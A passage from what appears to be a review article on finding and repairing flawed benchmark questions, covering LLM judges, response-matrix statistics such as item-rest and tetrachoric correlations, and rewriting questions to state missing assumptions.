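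|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 64% | 26% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet | 97% | 64% | 32% | 68% |
| Qwen 235B | 97% | 68% | 26% | 62% |

More than half of the rewritten questions broke a rule that the original had followed. Some of these new errors may be false alarms, because a judge that sometimes flags sound wording can do so again whenever the wording changes. Others occur because following one rule can mean breaking another. For instance, adding a condition to the correct option can make it the longest, which breaks the rule on equal length. Either way, a developer needs to check a repaired question against all the rules again, not only the one it first broke.

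### Does it help to add more judges?

Different models make different mistakes, so a second judge should catch some of what the first one misses. How much it helps depends on how the developer combines the two verdicts.

In *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?*, AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026) built QIMMA, a collection of tests for models that work in Arabic. Two open models, one from Qwen and one from DeepSeek, each scored every question out of ten by checking it against ten yes-or-no criteria. Native speakers reviewed a question if either model scored it below 7 or if the two scores differed a lot. Excluding programming tasks, the process removed 588 of about 52,200 items, or 1.1%. Of the 588, 436 came from ArabicMMLU, a set of school exam questions. The reviewers found missing answer keys, garbled text, and questions about tables that weren't there.

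This is a sensible way to find badly flawed questions, but it would probably overlook most missing assumptions. A question has to fail four of the ten criteria to score below 7. If its only fault is an unstated convention, both models might give it 9 out of 10. Because the score is high and the models agree, no person reviews the question. A single serious failure should be enough to send a question to review, whatever its total score.

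AlQadi and colleagues write that flagging disagreements "consistently surfaced issues that neither model would have caught independently". That is plausible for questions where the models read a cultural reference or a dialect word differently. But people reviewed only the flagged questions, so the number of flaws that both models missed is unknown. Reviewing a sample of a few hundred unflagged questions would have provided an estimate.

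Another design uses only models. In *SPM-Bench*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model write 2,703 questions about microscope images from physics papers. Four other models then rated 200 of the questions from 1 to 5 on five scales. Clarity got the lowest average, 3.96. Xiao and colleagues take the ratings as strong evidence of "near-expert quality", but no expert rated the questions, so nobody knows how a 4 from these judges compares with an expert's rating. The judges also differed from one another, with overall averages ranging from 3.86 for GPT-5.5 to 4.71 for a Qwen model.

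An average rating also can't be turned into a flaw rate. A clarity score of 3.96 could mean that nearly every question got a 4, or that 74% got a 5 and 26% got a 1, in which case a quarter of the benchmark would be unusable. As with the BenchBench raters, a yes-or-no verdict with a reason would have been more useful than a scale.

### Comparing a question with its solution

The best results come from an audit that gave the judges much more than the question. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, checked benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out longer tasks with software tools. Each task has a written instruction, a reference program that produces the official answer, and a grading script or model. The judge gets all of these in one prompt and looks for mismatches between them.

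One of the benchmarks was BixBench, a set of data-analysis tasks from biology. Domain experts had already reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17 of them. Tu and colleagues split these revisions into 24 problems, 21 of which were incomplete instructions. For example, one task is to find which genes differ in activity between patients and a control group. The reference program adjusts for the patients' sex, but the instruction doesn't include this step. Another task is to compute an average density, but the instruction doesn't specify whether to average over the whole genome or over the chromosomes. These tasks have the same kind of flaw as the covariance question, and in this field a different choice can change the answer completely.

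Five models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic audited the 50 tasks for less than $15 in total. Together they identified 20 of the 24 problems exactly and another 3 partly. The paper doesn't count the incomplete instructions separately, but its details of the misses imply that the models found 17 or 18 of the 21 exactly and 20 at least partly. The one that no model found was an undefined "frequency ratio". A language model also decided which findings matched which problems. Replacing it with either of two other models lowered the number of exact matches from 20 to 19 or 17, but hardly changed the number of at least partial matches.

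No single model came close to the combined result. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found 13 problems exactly, and the others found between 8 and 12. If the five models had missed problems independently of each other, they would have missed only about one of the 24 between them:

$$24 \times 0.542 \times 0.625 \times 0.500 \times 0.458 \times 0.667 \approx 1.2.$$

Each factor is the share of problems that one of the models failed to identify exactly. Together, the models actually missed four problems. Some problems were harder for every model, so adding a sixth or seventh judge would help less than this calculation suggests.

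Of the models' 383 findings, 111 matched an expert revision at least partly. Tu and colleagues sorted the other 272 and considered 24 strong evidence of a real inconsistency. These described five separate problems, because several models had reported the same ones. In one case, the reference program silently dropped two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five models noticed this, but the experts hadn't marked it. Most of the remaining findings were complaints about grading, disputes over defensible scientific choices, or requests for information that the agent already had. Sorting all 272 took less than an hour, which is little time to spend on finding most of the incomplete instructions.

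Three parts of the prompt seem particularly useful for missing assumptions. The judge goes through the reference program line by line and compares it with the instruction. It then has to ask, for each missing detail, whether the agent could look it up. The name of a column in a data file is fair to leave out, because the agent can open the file. A significance threshold is not, because nothing in the files would reveal which one the program's author chose. When a problem could be either a fault in the program or a gap in the instruction, the judge reports it as a gap in the instruction. (This last rule makes it easier for findings to match the experts' revisions, which were mostly of that kind.)

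A judge of exam questions usually has no program to inspect. The nearest equivalent is a worked solution that includes the assumptions behind each step. If the covariance question comes with only the answer "1.25", the judge has no assumptions to check against the question. But when the solution includes "divide by 4, treating the data as the whole population", the judge can look for that condition in the question and find that it isn't there. Developers should therefore ask the model that writes a question to write out its solution too, and give that solution to the judge.

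### Do judges find too few problems or too many?

Studies disagree on whether a language model can detect a missing assumption. Survey designers have a similar task, because a respondent who has to guess what a question means may give a useless answer. In *Survey question evaluation at scale*, Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 review 118 draft survey questions with a standard checklist of 27 yes-or-no decisions, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 review 30 of them. The models found fewer problems than the students who had written the questions, even though one would expect writers to overlook gaps in their own work. The students were novices, and they found fewer problems than experts did.

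Roberts and colleagues describe an earlier study, by Metheney and Yehle (2025), that found the reverse. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 applied a shorter version of the same checklist to 262 survey questions. In about 15% of cases the models flagged a problem that the human expert had not, and in about 5% they missed one that the expert had flagged. Many of the extra flags were for unfair presumptions and undefined reference periods, such as asking how often somebody exercises without giving a time period. An undefined period is a missing assumption, so at least some of these flags may have been correct.

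The two results don't necessarily conflict. How many problems a judge reports compared with a person depends heavily on how strict the judge's instructions are and how strict the person is. In the study by He and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol caught nearly all the ambiguous questions but also flagged about half of the clear ones that looked ambiguous. A judge that passes all borderline cases will flag fewer clear questions but miss more ambiguous ones. Counting flags therefore reveals little about how well a judge can tell the two kinds of question apart. Measuring that requires labelled examples of both.

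Some prompt changes seem to make the judge better, not just stricter or more lenient. Roberts and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Tao and colleagues in which Gemini 1.5 Pro looked for flaws in 66 survey questions. It did better when the prompt included examples of both flawed and flawless questions. Combining several runs also reduced false alarms. For missing assumptions, the flawless examples should include fair questions that leave something unsaid, such as one asking for the derivative of sin *x*. Otherwise the judge may learn to flag any unstated assumption.

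### When the judge makes the same assumption as the writer

A judge that divides by 4 by default, as the writer of the covariance question did, will agree with the key and probably call the question clear instead of reporting the missing assumption. Tu and colleagues describe the same problem in people, noting that benchmark makers become attached to their own solutions and take for granted choices that nobody else would know about.

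Asking the same judge several times helps little. A judge that resembles the model that wrote the question may read it the same way 95% of the time, and then five independent attempts would expose the missing assumption less than a quarter of the time. A model from another company is a better judge than a copy of the writer, but the overlapping misses in the BixBench audit show that it won't be fully independent.

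It also helps to hide the answer key from the judge at first. In SPM-Bench, GPT-5.5 chose exactly the right set of options for only 55% of the questions, but as a judge it rated the correctness of the keys 4.03 out of 5 on average. Seeing the keys may have helped it correct its mistakes, or it may have accepted keys that there was good reason to doubt. Xiao and colleagues had no human ratings that could distinguish between these explanations.

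A more direct approach is to ask the judge for two readings that lead to different answers. In the notation from the beginning, it has to find assumptions $b_1$ and $b_2$ in $B(q)$ such that

$$\mathrm{ans}(q,b_1) \neq \mathrm{ans}(q,b_2).$$

The judge would see only the stem. It would list the assumptions a competent reader might make, give the answer under each, and flag the question only if the answers differ. For the covariance question, it should produce "population, 1.25" and "sample, 1.67". This asks the judge to search for a counterexample instead of giving an opinion. It prompts a judge that divides by 4 by default to look for an alternative, and almost any current model can supply the other formula. Requiring two different answers also filters out harmless alternatives, such as whether to round a result that is already a whole number.

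The closest thing to a test of this idea is a second version of the audit by Tu and colleagues, in which the judges also saw how an agent had attempted the task. The prompt describes the agent's program as "one plausible interpretation of the task, not as ground truth". On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks from several sciences, GPT-5.4 identified 10 of 12 defects exactly with this addition, up from 7. The auditing process had itself found these 12 defects, so the test was not very demanding. On BixBench, where the judges saw only summaries of the agents' work, the five models together went from 20 exact matches to 21, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 13 to 8. The one new match concerned an instruction to run a "KEGG enrichment" analysis, for which biologists have two different methods. The judges did not identify this ambiguity exactly until they saw which method an agent had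 used.

A model asked for two readings of a question will nearly always supply them, even if it has to propose that *x* is in degrees or that the car in a physics problem is driving on the Moon. At the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, if 50 of 1,000 such questions were flawed, the judge would flag about 540 questions, including 46 or 47 of the flawed ones. The prompt therefore also needs to require that an expert who saw the alternative reading would accept it as defensible. A different model can make a first selection by arguing that the alternative is a mistake, and a person can decide the remaining cases. Deciding them is much quicker than reviewing each question from scratch, because the person already has both answers and the assumptions behind them.

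Neither Balepur and colleagues nor Tu and colleagues tested a prompt that requires two answers, and such a prompt wouldn't work for every missing assumption. A judge given only "What share of patients relapse within a year?" can't calculate two answers, because it has no study results to work from. It can still list facts that would change the answer, such as the disease, the country and the age group. To find out which of these the question must state, the judge needs the whole hospital report, including page 3, and has to check whether the question states each condition attached to the 31%.

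## Can the pattern of answers from many models reveal a flawed question?

An LLM judge looks for flaws by reading the question, so it may miss an unstated assumption that it fills in the same way the writer did. Test developers also look at who answered correctly, which doesn't require reading the question. If success on a test depends on a single ability, stronger test-takers should do better than weaker ones on every item. An item that strong test-takers tend to fail and weak ones tend to pass is therefore suspect, whatever its subject.

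In a benchmark, the test-takers are language models. Their results form a response matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. Each cell contains a 1 if the model answered the item correctly and a 0 if it didn't.

### A small response matrix

Suppose six models answer five questions. Question 5 is the covariance question, with no answer options and 1.25 as the correct answer in the key. Models C, D and F answer 1.25, while A, B and E answer 1.67.

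| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score on Q1 to Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The item-rest correlation measures whether models that do well on the rest of the test also tend to get this item right. For question 5, the rest scores have a mean of 2, and the six models differ from it by 2, 1, 1, −1, −1 and −2. Half the models got question 5 right, so their results on it differ from the mean by −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying these differences model by model and adding the products gives −2. The squared differences add up to 12 for the rest scores and 1.5 for question 5, so

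$$r = \frac{-2}{\sqrt{12 \times 1.5}} \approx -0.47.$$

The same calculation for questions 1 to 4, each against its own rest score, gives 0.66, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.66. Question 5, the one with the missing assumption, stands out.

Six models are too few to be sure, though. Three correct answers can fall among six models in 20 ways, and 5 of those give a correlation of −0.47 or lower, so chance alone would produce a correlation this low a quarter of the time.

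A bigger problem is that the correlation can miss the flaw. If the key is 1.67 instead, models A, B and E are right, the correlation becomes +0.47, and question 5 looks as good as the others, even though it still doesn't specify the divisor. The correlation reveals a conflict between the key and the way strong models read the question, and a missing assumption only sometimes causes one.

Real items vary just as widely. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) plots three items from MMLU, one with a correlation of 0.84 and two near or below zero. Some models that did well on the rest of MMLU did worse on those two.

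### Nine benchmarks, fifty suspects each

The largest test of this idea with expert reviewers comes from Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. They start from the fact that most benchmarks report a single number, the share of correct answers, and work out what would justify this. Suppose that the number of correct answers contains everything the results reveal about a model's ability, and that a model's answers are independent of each other once its ability is fixed. It follows that the test measures one ability $\theta$, and that model $i$ answers item $j$ correctly with probability

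$$P(X_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i - z_j)}},$$

where $z_j$ is the item's difficulty. Test theorists call this the Rasch model. Under it, the chance of success on every item rises with ability, and two quantities that both rise with ability can't have a negative covariance across models. So no two items should be negatively correlated.

Few real benchmarks fit the Rasch model, in which every item separates strong models from weak ones equally well. But the covariance argument needs only the weaker assumption that a model's chance of answering each item correctly rises with a single ability.

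Truong and colleagues turn this into three statistics. For $M$ models and $N$ items, with $S$ as a model's total score, they are

$$\bar\rho_j = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\rho_{jk}, \qquad Z_j = \frac{\sqrt{M-1}\,\sum_{k\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(X_j,X_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k\neq j}\mathrm{Var}(X_j)\,\mathrm{Var}(X_k)}}, \qquad r_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_j,S)}{\sigma_{X_j}\sigma_S}.$$

The average tetrachoric correlation, $\bar\rho_j$, treats each right-or-wrong result as a hidden continuous performance that either did or didn't pass a threshold, and estimates how strongly those hidden performances correlate. The scalability coefficient, $Z_j$, compares an item's covariances with those expected by chance. The item-total correlation, $r_j$, uses the full score, including the item itself. This raises the correlation for question 5 from −0.47 to −0.13, although the difference nearly disappears in a benchmark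 with hundreds of items. The sum of covariances in $Z_j$ equals the item's covariance with the rest score, so $Z_j$ is negative exactly when the item-rest correlation is.

The researchers first tried the statistics on 997 GSM8K questions that 90 models had answered. An earlier audit had judged 88 of the questions invalid. All three statistics found invalid questions sooner than simpler measures such as the variance of the models' results, but none found them all, and each flagged a somewhat different set.

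They then used the average tetrachoric correlation to pick the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks, using answers from 40 to 91 models per benchmark. The benchmarks were GSM8K, four sets of MMLU subjects, the medical exam benchmark MedQA, the science benchmark OpenbookQA, a set of Thai exams, and AIR-Bench, which tests whether models handle harmful requests safely. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the medical questions, a native speaker reviewed the Thai questions, and one of AIR-Bench's original authors reviewed the safety prompts.

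On the benchmark with the highest precision of the nine, 84% of the 50 flagged questions were flawed. The paper gives this figure as the maximum, but *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a news article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), presents it as the precision across all nine.

Many of the confirmed flaws are missing assumptions. In one GSM8K question, Ezra reads twice as many books as Ahmed in an hour, has read 300, and decides to read 150 more. The question asks how many they have read altogether. The answer key, 675, assumes that Ahmed also keeps reading, at half Ezra's speed. If Ahmed stops after the first hour, the answer is 600. An MMLU question asks for the second most common hospital-acquired infection, but the answer depends on the country and year. Another asks what "American multiplication table" meant. The key is population growth, but the phrase isn't a standard term, and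 the question seems to rely on a chapter of the textbook it came from. Generated questions have the same flaw when they rely on a source passage that the test-taker never sees.

An AIR-Bench prompt shows how a flaw can reverse the usual pattern. It asks, in thick slang, for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" who runs a technology company. Models that misread "bird", which can mean a woman, wrote about actual birds and did better on the safety test than models that interpreted the request correctly.

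The reviewers also counted grading errors as flaws, such as the grading software rejecting "$7.00" when the key was 7. The 84% is therefore not the share of flagged questions with a missing assumption, or even the share with a fault in the question or key.

### High precision can hide low recall

A reviewer who checks 50 questions can find at most 50 flawed ones. GSM8K had 88 known invalid questions, so even perfect precision would have given a recall of 57%. At 84% precision, the reviewer would have found 42 of them, or 48%. The full total was higher than 88, because the expert found another 16 that the earlier audit had missed. In AIR-Bench, the 50 flagged prompts are less than 1% of 5,693. If 5% of all the prompts were flawed, 42 confirmed flaws would be about 15% of the flawed prompts.

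The study also doesn't report how often the same experts would have found flaws in randomly chosen questions. That matters because people may look harder for flaws in questions they know are suspect.

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, evaluated the whole ranking instead of just its top. They calculated how often a randomly chosen bad item ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. For the item-rest correlation, this was 87% on both GSM8K and a set of five MMLU subjects, and 79% on high-school mathematics. Their own, more elaborate statistic scored 87%, 86% and 91% respectively. These are good results, but a reviewer would still have to read many sound items to find the flawed ones. At 87%, if 50 of 1,000 items are flawed, a flawed item has on average about 124 sound ones ranked above it.

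### Wrong keys are easier to find than missing assumptions

Nearly all strong models will miss a question if its answer key is wrong. They may split between two answers if the question is missing an assumption, but a split is a weaker sign of a flaw.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this difference in how strong models behave. They collected answers from 114 models to about 21,000 items. Some were science and mathematics questions, but most asked a model to choose the better of several replies to a user. For each item they fitted a curve with a floor $c$ and a ceiling $d$:

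$$P = c + \frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

Here $b$ is the item's difficulty, $a$ is how sharply the curve changes with ability, and the ceiling $d$ is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with $d=1$ and once with $d=0$, and flagged it if the second curve, on which stronger models do worse, fit the answers better.

After reading arguments for the keyed answer and the main alternative, GPT-5.4 judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had a wrong key. This calculation leaves out items for which it considered both answers acceptable. Items that depend on a convention, or have no single best answer for some other reason, tended to rank lower. When Land and Bikel counted these items as flawed too, precision was 81% over all 874 flagged items.

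Their figures also allow a rough estimate of recall. About 3% of the 18,290 unflagged items, or roughly 550, had a wrong or disputable key, compared with about 710 of the flagged items. The method therefore found a little over half of the flaws that GPT-5.4 identified. If GPT-5.4 also filled in a missing assumption without identifying it, neither number would include that flaw.

One GSM8K question in their data works almost exactly like question 5 in the small matrix. James hires a carriage for four hours and gets one free. The first paid hour costs $15, and "each hour after that is twice the cost". If the price doubles every hour, the total is $15 + $30 + $60 = $105. If every later hour costs twice the first, it is $15 + $30 + $30 = $75. The key is $75, but 107 of 134 models, including all the strongest reasoning models, answered $105, so the question ranked as suspicious. If the key had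 been $105, the strong models would have been marked right and the question would have looked excellent, even though its wording was just as ambiguous.

This suggests that response patterns will catch fewer missing assumptions in generated questions than in the questions these studies used. Most of those came from exams or human writers, who sometimes choose a reading that models don't. When a language model writes both the question and the answer key, the key is more likely to follow the reading that other models also prefer. None of these studies tested this prediction, but it follows from how the method works.

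### How many models does it take?

Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Their method's precision on GSM8K rose as they added models and as the set became more varied.

So many models are necessary because, with only a few, a sound item can easily look flawed by chance. If a sound item has a true correlation of 0.3 with the rest of the test, the usual approximation for correlations gives about a 21% chance of observing a negative correlation with ten independent models, and about a 0.3% chance with 80. In a benchmark with 1,000 such items, that is about 210 false alarms with ten models and 3 with 80. Models from the same family often make the same mistakes, so 80 real models provide less information than 80 independent ones.

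Land and Bikel removed models from their panel to measure how precision changed. Precision among the 100 most suspicious items was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with 7.

An unreleased benchmark has no response matrix unless its developer collects one. Developers can do this because many models have weights anyone can download, but running 70 models on 1,000 questions produces 70,000 answers to collect and grade. Zheng and colleagues ran ten models on most of the generated questions in BenchBench. They report that question-writing models with more invalid questions also wrote questions that separated strong from weak models less well (a correlation of −0.62), but this correlation is based on only six question-writing models and shrinks to about −0.15 without GPT-5 mini.

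Asking a model to predict the pattern doesn't solve the problem either. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) found that models were unreliable at directly estimating how well reading-comprehension items separate strong students from weak ones. Simulating the test with answers from a varied group of models worked better, but the resulting estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with the values from real students.

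### One model's doubts

A single model can provide some evidence if the probabilities it assigns to the answers are available. In *Generate-Then-Validate*, Wei, Stamper and Carvalho (2026) used Phi-2, a small open model, both to write multiple-choice questions on environmental science and to check them. To check a question, they shuffled the options, added "none of the above", and measured the probability that Phi-2 assigned to each letter as its next word. They kept the question only if one of the original options had a probability above 90%.

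For a question about which factor contributes most to mangrove degradation, the probabilities were 28% for climate change, 20% for overfishing, 13% for pollution, 24% for urbanisation and 15% for "none of the above". The question fails the check, which is reasonable because the answer could depend on the region and period.

Phi-2 wrote 8,200 questions. Simple format rules cut these to 6,043, the probability check cut them to 3,426, and a check that each question fitted its learning objective left 3,205. Seven science teachers then answered 64 of the remaining questions without seeing the answer key. They agreed well with each other (chance-corrected agreement was 0.70), and their majority answer matched Phi-2's on 58 of the 64.

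In 6 of the 64 sampled cases, or 9%, Phi-2 was confident and most of the teachers chose a different answer. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 19%. Nobody reviewed the 2,617 questions that the probability check removed, so the check's precision is unknown. Many of those questions may have been sound but too hard for Phi-2, and losing them would be a serious drawback for a benchmark meant to challenge much stronger models.

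Raising the threshold to 95% increased the agreement between Phi-2 and the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro from a kappa of 0.67 to 0.91. Wei and colleagues take this as an improvement in quality. But two models also agree when they share a mistake or an assumption. Of the 64 questions the teachers answered, Phi-2 differed from the majority on 6 and Gemini on 7, and on 4 of these both models gave the same answer. If their misses had been independent, they would have overlapped on fewer than one question. (The teachers may have been wrong on some of the four.)

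The check finds only questions on which the model hesitates, so the covariance question would pass if the model divided by 4 by default.

For questions without answer options, a developer can have a model answer several times and see how much the answers vary, as the HLE-Verified auditors did. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses both the variation and the correctness of repeated answers, mainly from Qwen3 models, to pick out items for review.

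### Disagreement among a few strong solvers

A developer with only a few strong models should record each model's answer, not just whether it matched the key. If none match the key, a response matrix contains the same row of zeros whether ten models all answer $105 or give ten different answers, even though the two cases call for different checks.

| Answers from strong solvers | Possible explanations |
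|---|---|
| All match the key | The question is sound, or every solver fills in the same missing assumption |
| All give the same other answer | The key is wrong or follows a less common reading, or the solvers share a mistake |
| Split between two answers | An assumption is missing, or there is a common mistake |
| Many different answers | The question is very hard or can't be answered as written |

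If solvers made mistakes independently, their agreement on an answer that differs from the key would be very strong evidence that the key is wrong. Suppose three solvers each get 20% of sound questions wrong, and their mistakes are spread evenly over ten plausible values. The chance that all three give the same wrong answer is $0.2^3 \times 0.1^2$, or 8 in 100,000. If the key is wrong, all three give the same correct answer about half the time ($0.8^3 = 51\%$). Real solvers share misreadings, so the evidence is weaker, but questions with this pattern are still the obvious ones to check first.

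Counting how many models miss an item finds wrong keys about as well as fitting curves does. When Land and Bikel ranked items by how many of the ten strongest models gave an answer different from the key, 91.5% of the top 200 had a wrong key, compared with 95% when they ranked by their fitted curves. On the smallest panel, with seven models, counting did slightly better than the curves. They used all 114 models' results to pick the ten strongest, but a developer could pick ten from published rankings on other benchmarks.

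Items that every model misses need separate handling because their scores are all zero, so they have no variance and their correlation is undefined. Land and Bikel had to leave 27 such items out of their fit. After inspecting them by hand, they judged the answer key wrong for 22 and disputable for the other 5. Most of these items involved choosing between two replies, so the result may not carry over to exam questions. *RTL-BenchMT* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for writing chip-design code, also treated tasks that all models failed as candidates for manual review. It found that around 10% of the test cases in each benchmark were ambiguous.

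Comparing a large and a small model from the same family requires even fewer solvers. *Benchmark^2* (2026) counts an inversion whenever the stronger model fails a question that the weaker one answers correctly. A single inversion may be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation when the same question causes inversions in several families.

### Sound questions that look flawed

A hard question can produce the same pattern as a wrong answer key. Land and Bikel's method flagged 6 of the 165 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions written by experts and checked by other experts. On these six, weak models guessed almost at random, while stronger models' greater knowledge led them to a plausible wrong option. With four options, guessing is right 25% of the time, so a strong model that chooses the plausible wrong option scores worse than a weak one. Land and Bikel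 note that the responses alone can't distinguish this case from a wrong answer key. They counted all six as false alarms without having experts check them again, so some may be flawed.

A question may also measure a second ability that belongs in the benchmark. Truong and colleagues extend their model to cover this case, giving each model a list of abilities and each item a list of weights $\lambda_j$ on them. The covariance between items $j$ and $k$ then has approximately the sign of $\lambda_j^\top \Sigma \lambda_k$, where $\Sigma$ describes how the abilities vary together across models. The covariance stays positive if every ability helps and models that are good at one tend to be good at the others. But it can turn negative if models that are good at one ability tend to be bad at another, even when neither question is flawed.

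One of the flagged Thai exam questions asks what a doctor should do when the national anthem starts while they are running to an emergency. Thais are expected to stand still for the anthem. The official answer is to keep running, but by a route where nobody will see. The reviewer called the question ambiguous because taking the quickest route is at least as defensible. An exam board might reply that it wanted to test knowledge of local expectations. If the models that know these expectations best are weak at the mathematics and logic in the rest of the exam, scores on this question will correlate negatively with scores on the rest, whether the reviewer or the board is right.

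Hardy and colleagues suggest calculating the statistics separately for each topic when a test measures several abilities. This would keep a small group of etiquette questions from looking flawed next to a large group on mathematics. But it leaves fewer questions for each comparison, and somebody has to sort the questions into topics first.

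## Can a flawed question be repaired by stating what was missing?

Adding "use the population formula" to the covariance question leaves 1.25 as the only correct answer, and the solver still has to know the formula. Adding "multiply the deviations pair by pair, add the products and divide by 4" also leaves a single answer, but anyone who can do arithmetic will find it. Scores would rise after either change, so the developer can't tell from a higher score whether the change repaired the question or told solvers how to answer it.

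### What makes a repair fair?

A fair addition rules out the other readings without making the expected answer easier to find for a solver who already had the intended reading. "Use the population formula" is fair because a solver who was already going to divide by 4 learns nothing from it.

Suppose a share $r$ of solvers choose the intended reading, a share $s$ of those reach the keyed answer, and nobody else reaches it. The original question's average score is then $rs$. If the other solvers are equally able, stating the missing assumption without hinting at the answer should raise the score to $s$. With $r = 50\%$ and $s = 60\%$, the score should rise from 30% to 60%. If it rises to 85%, the added text probably also hinted at the answer. A developer can estimate $s$ by asking solvers of the original question to state their assumptions, then scoring only those who chose the intended reading.

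Huang and colleagues, who found the Roman calendar question, also ran a rewriting experiment that produced both good and bad repairs. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite questions that a smaller model had classified as underspecified. One model was given the answer key and rewrote the question, and the other then answered the new version.

| Original question | What the rewriting model changed | Key | Effect |
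|---|---|---|---|
| Which month came second in the Roman calendar? | Added that March came first | April | Gives the answer away |
| Which informal label covers Rutgers and many Ivy League schools? | Added that they date from the colonial period | Colonial colleges | Gives away half the answer |
| What was the code name of a landing barge that provided hot meals? | Asked about the naval phase of the Normandy landings instead | Operation Neptune | Replaces the question |
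| Who was King of Siam during the sixth-deadliest single-day terrorist attack in the US? | Named the attack and its date in 1927 | King Prajadhipok | Removes a step |
| Who wrote "The Wedding March"? | Named the play, *A Midsummer Night's Dream* | Felix Mendelssohn | Mostly fair |

A better version of the first question would be "In the oldest Roman calendar, which month came second?" The solver would still have to know that this calendar began in March.

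No added assumption could have repaired the barge question, because Operation Neptune isn't the name of a barge under any reading. The rewriting model had to make the answer key correct, so it wrote a question to fit it. The Siam question did leave something unstated, since people can disagree about what counts as a terrorist attack. But identifying the attack was half the work, and solvers of the rewritten question no longer have to do it.

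The Wedding March repair is the cleanest of the five, although it also removed a phrase. The original question gave "Here Comes the Bride" as another name for the piece, but that is the popular name of a chorus by Richard Wagner, so Gemini's answer of Wagner was defensible.

After rewriting, GPT-4o's score, which measures the words its answers share with the keys, rose by 20 percentage points on Natural Questions (real Google searches), 17 on HotpotQA, 17 on FRAMES and 8 on TriviaQA. Gemini's rose by 11, 9 and 9 points on the first three and fell by 2 on TriviaQA. Huang and colleagues call this an "upper-bound analysis", which is fair because many of the published examples contain hints. They checked for leaks by counting the words each question shares with its key. The overlap usually increased but stayed small, at around 0.1 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. This check can't catch a hint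 like the one in the calendar question, which never mentions April.

The rewriting also left some questions unclear. On every dataset, the classifier still considered at least one in seven of the rewritten questions underspecified.

### Rewriting with answer-free context

In *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*, Majurski and Matuszek (2026) took more care to keep the answer out of the question. They used 11 public datasets and four benchmarks that models had generated from two recent documents. Their best-known result comes from biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

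That set came from an audit of this part of the exam by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature. FutureHouse reported in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/Biology Answers Are Likely Wrong* (2025) that published research directly contradicted 29% of the text-only answers in the two subjects. It then released 149 questions that had passed its checks, so wrong answer keys should be less of a problem in this set than in the full exam.

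The experiment starts with a question and a passage that supports its answer. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, removes whatever gives the answer away from the passage, leaving an answer-free context. A rewriting model then receives the question, the correct answer and this context, with instructions to fill in background and state assumptions without stating the answer or giving it away. It must also answer the rewritten question, which helps detect a change of subject.

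Next, gpt-oss-120b compares each new question and answer with the originals, and the researchers discard any pair that differs too much. The model also rates how far each question gives away its answer, from 1 to 10, and the researchers discard a rewritten question if it scores higher than the original. Finally, 19 models answer the remaining questions without seeing the context, and the researchers grade them using the original answer keys.

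On the HLE set, GPT-5 mini's score rose from 13.9% to 37.2% when the smaller gpt-oss-20b rewrote the questions. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 149, probably because the filters removed some. With about 140 questions left, correct answers would have risen from about 20 to about 52, far too large a change to be due to chance.

Across all models and datasets, rewriting raised scores by an average of 13.0 percentage points. Majurski and Matuszek also tried placing the answer-free context before the original question. Rewritten questions scored an average of 13.5 points higher than this version, which implies that adding the context alone lowered scores by about 0.4 points.

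But on the HLE set and the generated benchmarks, the rewritten questions had no consistent advantage over the original questions with the context placed before them. Much of GPT-5 mini's gain could therefore have come from information in the context, however the model received it. Majurski and Matuszek suggest that these questions need more reasoning and less recall, so the full context is more useful. They also note that these are the only datasets published after the models' training data ended. On the older datasets, models may have seen the material in training, and a more detailed question may have helped them recall it.

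The researchers rewrote every question, including those that were already clear. A detailed question can be easier than a short one even if the short one has only one reading, so we can't attribute the 13-point average entirely to the effect of missing assumptions.

### The rewriting model had seen the answer

Majurski and Matuszek write that a rewritten question and an original question with context are "on even footing information-wise". This isn't quite right, because the rewriting model received the correct answer, according to both the method description and the prompt in the appendix, while the models that answered the original question with context did not.

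One of their examples shows the difference. The original question, from SQuAD 2.0, asks what kind of lasers use zinc sulfide crystals. The answer-free context mentions that lasers contain these crystals, along with facts about luminous paint and wood preservative. The rewritten question asks which part of the electromagnetic spectrum such lasers generally operate in. Nothing in the context suggests that "kind" refers to the spectrum, so the rewriting model almost certainly got this from the answer.

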